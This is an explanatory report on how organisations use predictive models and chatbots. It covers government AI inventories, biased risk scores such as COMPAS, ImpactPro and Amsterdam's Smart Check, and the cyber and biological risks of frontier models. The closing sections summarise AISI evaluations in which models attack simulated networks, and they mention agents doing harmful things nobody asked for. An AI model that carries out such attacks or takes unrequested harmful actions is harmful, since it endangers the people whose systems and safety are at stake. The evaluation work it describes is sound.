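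The inventory also undercounts chatbot use, because one entry can represent any number of users. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the commercial file named Microsoft Copilot, but the form had no question about what staff did with it. FedScoop reported that, according to an OMB official, more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

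### Missing safeguards

Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 uses "high-impact" under the government's "principal basis" test. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of these. The Department of Health and Human Services listed the most uses of any agency, 447, but labelled only two high-impact.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an agency to answer questions about safeguards once a high-impact system is fully deployed. The questions cover testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, staff training, fail-safes, appeals and consultation. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

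AI Analytics reports that, for each safeguard, about 71% of high-impact uses have no answer. That share is of all 445 uses, including those still in development, for which answers aren't required yet. Das and colleagues instead looked only at deployed uses and found 102 blanks, or 45%, on the question about potential impacts. Those figures imply about 227 deployed high-impact uses, so the other 218 probably account for most of the 317 or 318 blanks that AI Analytics found for each safeguard.

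Brookings' percentage is higher because it counts a use as incomplete if even one item is missing. It may also count "in progress" as missing. The Justice Department gave that answer on staff training for all of its deployed high-impact systems. Only 16 high-impact uses in the inventory had an established appeal process. Even if all 16 were deployed, they would make up about 7% of the deployed total.

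An agency that left a blank may still have done the work. Veterans Affairs left 94 of the 102 blanks on potential impacts. After the April 2026 compliance deadline, it filled in its answers for most of those uses and moved the rest into categories that don't require answers. Das and colleagues found that reclassification had already removed some systems from scrutiny between 2024 and 2025. Of 272 uses that agencies had marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer high-impact a year later. Agencies had moved 28 of the 44 straight to "not high-impact", which required no justification, and they gave no explanation for 18 of the 28.

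### Chatbots and downloaded models

Individuals are the main users of closed general-purpose models. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort more than a million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. Nearly 80% of the conversations sought practical guidance, information or help with writing. About 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier, and only 4% were about programming.

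In its September 2025 economic index report, Anthropic found that coding made up 36% of conversations in Claude's chat application. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software handed over a task in 77% of exchanges instead of working through it with the model, compared with about half in the chat application.

Both studies come from the companies that sell the models, and only those companies have the usage records. The ChatGPT study leaves out business accounts, so it understates how much people use ChatGPT for work. Both studies are more than a year old and predate the current agents. These agents can work for hours on a single request, so message counts are a poor measure of their use.

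Nobody has equivalent conversation logs for open-weight models. The best substitute is traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah, Clark and colleagues analysed about 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. Open-weight models handled roughly a third of the traffic by late 2025. Just over half of the open-weight tokens went to role-play and storytelling, with programming second. Role-players have good reason to prefer open-weight models, since closed services often refuse violent or sexual material and can change their rules at any time.

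OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare options, so the one-third share probably doesn't hold for the whole market. The data don't include, for example, a company that contracts directly with OpenAI or a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers.

Download counts capture some of that private use, but poorly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) used records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files, to show that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in recent downloads. Downloads are useful evidence of whose models people want, but much weaker evidence of how much they use them. One download might serve a million customers or never be used, and automated software tests can download the same file thousands of times. Once the file is on a private machine, the developer may never learn how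 the model is used or misused.

Figures from finance give a rough idea of how businesses divide their use between frontier and open-weight models. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 76% of firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, but firms can also use its models through its online service, and Google publishes some open-weight models too, so these shares don't show how many firms run models themselves.

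### Why choose one kind over another?

A lender that wants to predict defaults could use boosted trees, which remained competitive with neural networks in TabArena and OmniTabBench, the benchmarks described earlier. Both benchmarks compared models built for tables, so they provide little evidence of how well a chatbot would assess a loan application. A lender with thousands of old loans can test a chatbot on them, and should do so before paying for anything larger than a boosted tree.

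Price matters less here than one might expect. Suppose a loan application takes up 2,000 tokens and the model writes a 200-token answer. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices for input and output tokens, the cost is:

2,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 200 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.006

Processing a million loan applications with Sol would cost $6,000, which is little for a lender that can lose thousands on one bad loan. Astra, at four times the price, would cost $24,000. But checking a billion card payments for fraud would cost $6 million with Sol, and each answer would have to arrive before the shopper gave up. A classical model needs only a little arithmetic per payment.

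For a small or unusual job, a chatbot costs less than a classical model. It needs only a prompt, while a classical model needs labelled records and someone who can fit and maintain it. A firm that wants to sort 500 complaint letters by subject, for example, has no reason to build a classifier. The Cambridge team suggests that this difference explains the rapid uptake of generative AI. Its spending figures fit that explanation, since more than half of the firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI, which wouldn't pay for much of an engineering team.

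Explainability is the best reason to keep a simple scorecard. A loan officer can point to the missed payment that pushed an applicant over the cut-off. A chatbot will also give a reason if asked, but that reason may not be what produced the answer. Firms seem less worried about this than regulators are. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 79% of regulators called explainability critical or important to their objectives, while 37% of firms saw a lack of it as an operational risk.

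Some organisations choose open-weight models for privacy, because a bank that runs one on its own machines doesn't have to send customer records to anyone. Traditional institutions were more likely than fintechs to keep their computing on their own premises or in a local cloud (39% against 23%). The privacy advantage mostly disappears if the bank rents the model from a hosting company, since the host then handles the records. Running a large model privately also requires expensive hardware that costs nearly as much idle as busy, so it makes most sense for organisations with steady demand or very sensitive data.

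Control is a related reason, because the customer of a closed model depends on the supplier's prices, rules and politics. The federal inventory lists 25 uses of Claude. Government Executive reports that the Trump administration later ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's software after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A supplier could not have switched off a model that an agency had downloaded, though the administration could still have ordered the agency to delete it.

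Many organisations accept this dependence anyway. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, 凤凰网 reports. Closed models are still the most capable ones on sale, and someone else maintains them. Those advantages are often enough for organisations to choose them for writing code or answering customers.

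### Users and people affected

Someone who opens ChatGPT has chosen to use it, can see the answer and can ignore it. When a lender uses a model to score a loan application, the lender is the user and the applicant is the person affected. The lender chooses the model, an employee or a program reads the score, and the applicant gets a decision they can't ignore. Most borrowers know that credit scores exist, but they rarely know that a particular lender's own model has also scored them, or what went into it.

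Adoption figures nearly always count users. In the Cambridge survey, a bank that scores two million people counts as one firm using classical machine learning. In the federal inventory, a tool that schedules meetings and a tool that helps decide disability claims are one entry each. These measures can make chatbots look far more important in people's lives than scoring systems, because they include each chatbot user but not the people being scored.

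Several of the federal entries are systems that affect people who have little say in them. The Social Security Administration uses a model to pick out disability claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly. Other models flag possibly wrong decisions for a second check. A human still makes each final decision, but Das and colleagues point out that by then the models have influenced which claims move fast and which get scrutiny. Claimants whose cases wait in the slower queue have no obvious way to find out why.

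PATTERN, which scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs labelled it high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. The label determines whether the agency has to report on testing, training and appeals, although an accurate score matters just as much to the prisoner under either label.

Appeals matter more to the people a system affects than to its users, who can usually stop using it. Homeland Security's Hurricane Score helped staff manage individuals' cases, and the department acknowledged that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements. In its 2024 entry for the system, the department described an established process for contesting outcomes. In the 2025 entry, it stated that the law precluded an appeal, without explaining the change. The department retired the system in July 2026.

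General-purpose models can also be used on people who did not choose them. When a recruiter pastes a hundred CVs into a chatbot, the applicants have not agreed to its use. In studies of chatbot conversations, this would count as one person getting help at work. The applicants may be worse off than borrowers facing a conventional scorecard, because the employer may have no record of the prompt, no test of its accuracy and no policy that mentions it.

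## How do classical predictive systems cause harm?

Institutions scored people with simple models for decades before chatbots were widely used, and most of the well-documented cases of harm come from those models. The scores cause harm when people act on them, such as when an official opens an investigation, a judge sets bail or a hospital selects patients. Even a model that performs roughly as claimed can lead to thousands of wrong decisions.

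### Rare outcomes

Suppose a welfare office scores 10,000 claimants, 1% of whom are committing fraud. Its model catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

True flags: 100 × 0.80 = 80

False flags: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Share of flagged people who are guilty: 80 / (80 + 495) = 14%

Six out of seven flagged people have done nothing wrong. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more flags than catching most of the fraudsters. The office could truthfully say that its model classifies 95% of claimants correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly.

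A stricter cut-off wrongly flags fewer people but misses more fraud. If the office flagged only the highest scores, it might catch half of the fraudsters and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. That would make 50 true flags and 99 false ones, so about a third of the flagged people would be guilty.

Real fraud rates are often low enough for this to matter. An advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates in Amsterdam put the share of fraudulent welfare applications at about 3%, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). At that rate, the first model above would be correct for 240 of the 725 people it flagged, or about one in three.

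The harm to a wrongly flagged person depends on what investigators do next. A letter asking for a missing payslip is a nuisance, but Amsterdam's investigators can also demand bank records, summon people to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. Their payments may also arrive late in the meantime.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the worst known example. The government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of claimants and, over six years, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the figure as 30,000 and adds that many decisions rested on incorrect data that parents had no way to challenge. Some families owed hundreds of thousands of euros as a result. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

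The algorithm was only part of the problem. Investigators also targeted families for other reasons, such as suspicions about their childminding agency, and officials often demanded the whole benefit back over a small paperwork error. With a more lenient repayment rule, the same false flags would have caused much less harm.

### The wrong target

A model learns to predict the outcome recorded in its data, which may differ from the outcome the institution wants to predict. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its records show whom the police arrested. An employer wants to know who will do the job well, but has sales figures or customer ratings. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues call this "target-construct mismatch", where the target is what the model predicts and the construct is what the institution wants to know.

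Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented the best-known case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American hospitals and insurers used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that gave the sickest people extra nursing and appointments. The software, which Wang, Kapoor and colleagues identify as Optum's ImpactPro, used predicted healthcare costs as a measure of need, which seems sensible because sick people usually cost more to treat.

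The researchers used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital to compare the health of people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the software automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, largely because they got less care. The software did not use race as an input, but it predicted low costs for people who were ill and rarely saw a doctor, and therefore ranked them as healthy.

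When a simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the developer on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

The repair is good evidence that an institution can fix a badly chosen target once somebody finds the problem. But the repair was incomplete, and the new target includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed, so people who rarely see doctors can still look healthier than they are. Finding the problem also required access to both scores and medical records, which patients don't have.

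### Unequal error rates

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the score had labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

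Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by a formula with four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low-risk.
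- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score labels high-risk.

The reoffenders with a correct high-risk label make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with a wrong one. Dividing the wrong labels by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, a difference in base rates forces a difference in false positive rates. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both:

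| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk (65%) | 325 | 195 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk | 542 | 325 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 217 | 130 |
| False positive rate | 217/500 = 43% | 130/700 = 19% |

A harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to get the label, even though the label is equally reliable in both groups. When the base rates differ, no adjustment can make all of these rates equal unless the predictions are perfect.

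ProPublica's Florida data covered 6,150 black and white defendants after filtering. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If the score had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, those base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider because the false negative rate was lower for black defendants. ProPublica counted scores above 4 out of 10 as "high-risk", which some critics said was too low a cutoff, but Chouldechova also found a large gap with a cutoff of 7.

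The false positive rate, which ProPublica measured, matters more to a defendant who won't reoffend, because it is the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk. Northpointe's side can answer that a judge needs a label to mean the same thing for defendants of every race. Equalising the false positive rates would probably require different cut-offs by race, so two people with the same estimated risk could get different labels.

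The harm also depends on how courts use the label. In Chouldechova's simplest example, people labeled high-risk get the maximum penalty and people labeled low-risk get the minimum. If those penalties differ by six months, harmless people in the 50% group above would serve an average of about a month and a half more than harmless people in the 30% group. Federal courts use a different score partly to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, so a wrong high-risk label there may benefit the person who receives it.

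Northpointe's defence relies on rearrest figures, and the formula doesn't account for any bias in arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, equal rearrest rates don't mean equal reoffending rates, and the base rates would be distorted too.

Better prediction would reduce the problem. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the table would fall to 10% and 4%. But COMPAS is far less accurate than that. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues cite research by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. A simple formula with two inputs was also nearly as accurate, although COMPAS had access to 137.

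### Changed conditions

Lenders and courts often use a model on people who differ from those in its training data. The Public Safety Assessment, a score for deciding whom to hold before trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the training data. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues report that this led courts to detain too many people. When the base rate is lower, a larger share of the people a model flags are flagged wrongly. For example, if a model catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, a fall in the base rate from 10% to 1% cuts the share of flags that are correct from about 64% to about 14%.

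A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also surprised hospitals. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, released it in 2017 and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool.

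Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At one of the alert levels that Epic recommended, the tool raised an alert in 18% of stays, and 12% of those alerts were right. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, the group an alert would have helped most.

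Timing, rather than differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's, probably accounts for much of the gap. When the researchers included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and antibiotics, and the tool used such orders as inputs. A model can therefore score well in an evaluation by predicting sepsis in patients whose doctors have already spotted it.

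Epic at first objected that the study had ignored the tuning hospitals do before they turn the tool on. In 2022 it stopped selling the single version meant for all hospitals. It began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients, changed the definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. These changes address the right problems, but local training also means that a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

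Institutions' own decisions can distort the training data too. One hospital model treated asthma as a sign of low risk because doctors tended to send patients with asthma to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that trusted the model and stopped sending them there would have put them in danger. Similarly, lenders have repayment records only for people whose loans they approved, so they can't easily discover when they were wrong to turn someone down.

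### Should institutions predict people at all?

Wang and Kapoor wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, Kapoor's co-author on *AI Snake Oil*. The paper argues that these failures aren't due to chance. "Predictive optimization" is roughly what *AI Snake Oil* calls predictive AI, limited to systems that use machine learning and inform decisions about individuals. The term doesn't cover a model that predicts which neighbourhoods will have crime, or one that copies how human graders marked old essays.

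They reviewed 387 reports and articles, found 47 candidate systems and chose eight consequential ones, including COMPAS, ImpactPro, the lender Upstart and the hiring company HireVue. They then checked each against seven flaws. The wrong target, changed conditions and unequal performance between groups are three of them. The others are that:

- an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision
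- social outcomes are hard to predict with any method
- people can't properly contest the result
- people change their behaviour to get a better score

An accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. A model might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring won't help if the reason is that the family is moving to another city. Decisions can also change the outcome being predicted. Charging a risky borrower more makes default more likely, and a high bail amount may make reoffending more likely.

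Each of the eight systems showed some evidence of all seven flaws. Developers justify such systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so the 2023 draft concludes that the systems are "presumptively illegitimate" until the developer shows otherwise. The abstract of the 2024 published version instead states that the concerns cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms". The draft allows for differences in stakes, so an advertiser predicting who wants a holiday would have less to justify than a court. It also suggests alternatives, such as a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

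The evidence that all eight applications have all seven flaws is only partial or circumstantial in more than half of the 56 combinations, which Wang, Kapoor and colleagues attribute largely to secrecy and a lack of research. They also chose the eight for their importance, so the sample can't show how common the flaws are among the many routine scoring systems that get little attention.

The main reply is that someone has to make these decisions, and people are not very good at making them. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that traditional rules are often crude and untested. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges' decisions with a model's predictions. They trained gradient-boosted trees on several hundred thousand New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict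 which defendants would fail to appear in court if released, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law.

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the study relied on the fact that similar cases reached strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. It started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the model choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results.

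The model did much better than the judges. They had released nearly half of the defendants whom it ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. In the simulation, following the model cut missed appearances by about a quarter while jailing the same number of people. Alternatively, the city could have jailed about 42% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances. It could have reduced racial disparities in jailing at the same time.

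This result is a serious problem for the idea that prediction is illegitimate by default, because the alternative is a judge who predicts less accurately and whom nobody audits. But the result comes from a simulation, and real judges don't have to follow a score. Stevenson (2018) found that when Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions, releases increased only slightly, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

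Wang, Kapoor and colleagues would add that the model's only options are jail and release. A court could instead help defendants get to their hearings, but a model trained to pick people for jail won't recommend that. Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about an earlier paper by Kleinberg and others, which compared some policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast is enough for that decision because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, but most decisions about people do affect the outcome being predicted.

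The demand that developers justify their systems seems right for courts and welfare offices, where people can't go elsewhere. But calling the whole category of predictive systems illegitimate goes too far. A lender that predicts default is predicting roughly what it cares about, and it can check the results. In either setting, the fair test is whether the score outperforms the existing process in the place that will use it.

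### Amsterdam's careful attempt

From 2019, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. City staff consulted outside experts, assessed the effect on human rights and dropped inputs such as age after the benefit recipients' council objected. The recipients' council still opposed the project.

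The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which is related to boosted trees and lets staff see how much each input adds to the score. It used 15 inputs, including assets and previous benefits but not gender or nationality, and the city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, staff checked each flagged application before investigating it fully, and another employee made the final decision.

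The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and had the city run tests on real outcomes. These are the results for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

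The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests the opposite, since flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The COMPAS dispute involved the same kind of conflict between measures. The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

The city did so by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to past cases where a non-Western applicant had needed investigation, and more to those where a Western applicant had. For cases that had needed no investigation, it did the reverse. On the test data, this removed most of the gap between the groups. It also widened the gap in the last row, and parents became more likely to be wrongly flagged compared with other applicants. The city hadn't checked for an effect on parents.

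In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original bias. The city ended the project that November, having spent roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

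The excess of flags probably came from a cut-off that was too low, because more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the wider welfare population. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If there were 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of them, a 22% difference would mean 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would appear by chance almost one time in five.

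Amsterdam designed its model carefully and still got a bad one, but careful testing led the city to stop it after a few months. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The newsroom found bias against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers, and the city suspended the system.

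Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. When the city dropped the model, it went back to relying on these caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a decision. It was a reasonable one, since the model had shown no clear advantage, but the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on the caseworkers' biases.

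### Hiring tools in court

Rejected job applicants rarely get evidence like Amsterdam's. The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its recruitment system. Some of the rejections came within hours of his application, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

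The case rests on "disparate impact", meaning that an apparently neutral practice does disproportionate harm to a protected group. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate, and the judge rejected their claims that it did. The plaintiffs argue that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing staff, so the tools favour applicants who resemble those staff. Workday denies this and says that the tools assess only qualifications.

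A central question is whether the seller of a hiring tool can be liable when the employer does the hiring. The court found that Workday was not an employment agency but might be the employers' "agent", because the employers had plausibly handed over some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin also held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026).

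Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that in another ruling in June, Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday had allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. Amsterdam's designers worried about a similar problem, in which a seemingly neutral input stands in for a protected characteristic.

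None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide group action, but the plaintiffs had to meet only a "low bar", as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) put it. More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the wider class action the plaintiffs want. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

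Workday's filings show how hard such a case is to prove. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the case. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained from the company don't include it. Workday may be right about both, but applicants can't see whether an employer switched a feature on, and a company that doesn't record age can't easily show that its tool is fair to older people.

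Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome (rejection or silence) from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. People who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the feature made a difference. A useful comparison would cover all applicants, including those who got the job.

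### Who can misuse a score?

Someone who stole a bank's credit model could do little with it except work out how to get a better score. The people being scored can do some of that without access to the model. Job applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement, and borrowers take out store cards to improve their credit record. A COMPAS questionnaire asked defendants whether they agreed that some people need a beating to send them a message, and most could guess which answer would lower their risk score. Such gaming makes scores less accurate and favours people who know how the system works, but it does limited damage.

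The institution that owns the system can do far more because it has the records, chooses the target and the cut-off, and can act on the result. A police force could train an accurate model to maximise speeding fines when the public wanted safer roads. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes an Amnesty International investigation into Really Single, an algorithm that Denmark's benefits authority used to predict whether claimants were secretly living with a partner. The inputs included "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns, and predicting this more accurately would be no less intrusive.

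Secrecy makes this kind of misuse easier. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's system scored people on their mental health history, relationships and the languages they spoke, and that few of them knew it. The consultancy Accenture had built the model. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that city officials gave reporters key information about it only by accident.

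An institution doesn't need machine learning to do this sort of harm. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which they had correctly reported no income. The government then told people to disprove the resulting debt or pay it.

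Robodebt produced more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people, and a royal commission condemned it in 2023. Its central calculation was a division by 26, so a ban on machine learning would not have prevented it, although critics often list it among AI scandals. A rule that let people contest a debt before paying might have prevented it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues likewise class Indiana's automated welfare system as hand-written rules, outside their argument about prediction.

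Amsterdam could also use the same records to help the people in them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed Smart Check, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Someone wrongly flagged by that system would lose a few minutes reading a letter.

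## What risks come with the most capable closed models?

Some risks of frontier models grow with capability. Unlike a credit model, a frontier model might give expert help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which could be disastrous even if only a handful of people received it. An agent that does something harmful nobody asked for could also be disastrous. Other risks grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives one user in a million dangerous medical advice, it will probably harm nobody if it has a thousand users, but it could harm 700 people if it has 700 million.

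### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures frontier models' hacking ability in two ways. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". In cyber ranges, it must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

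OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later matched the 3 out of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A newer version of Mythos Preview scored 6 out of 10. It was also the first model to complete a second range, built around industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank these models, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but models from a year earlier would have scored zero.

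AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it thought that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The difference is large over a year:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times longer

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times longer

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so those tasks can no longer measure how capable such models are.

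These scores don't show that a model could break into a well-run bank. AISI told the models to attack and gave them access to the network. The ranges had no defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. However, AISI capped how much computation each attempt could use, and the models were still improving when they reached the cap.

Newer closed models are better at some kinds of cyberattack. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% success rate on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. The score for evasion, a skill that probably matters most against a monitored network, barely changed (52% against 51%). Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful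 attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI rates such risks under its *Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity after the model found and combined flaws in a browser and in a hardened operating system. Its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, are both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI therefore sells models to the public that it would consider dangerous if they had no safeguards.

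The same skills help people find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have the advantage. That advantage depends on defenders getting good models first and having the staff to install the fixes, which a small hospital may lack.

### Biological weapons

The main fear about biology is that a model could help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen by giving the guidance an experienced colleague would. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reports that OpenAI tightened its controls in June 2026 as its models neared the top of its scale for biology, and that Anthropic took similar steps.

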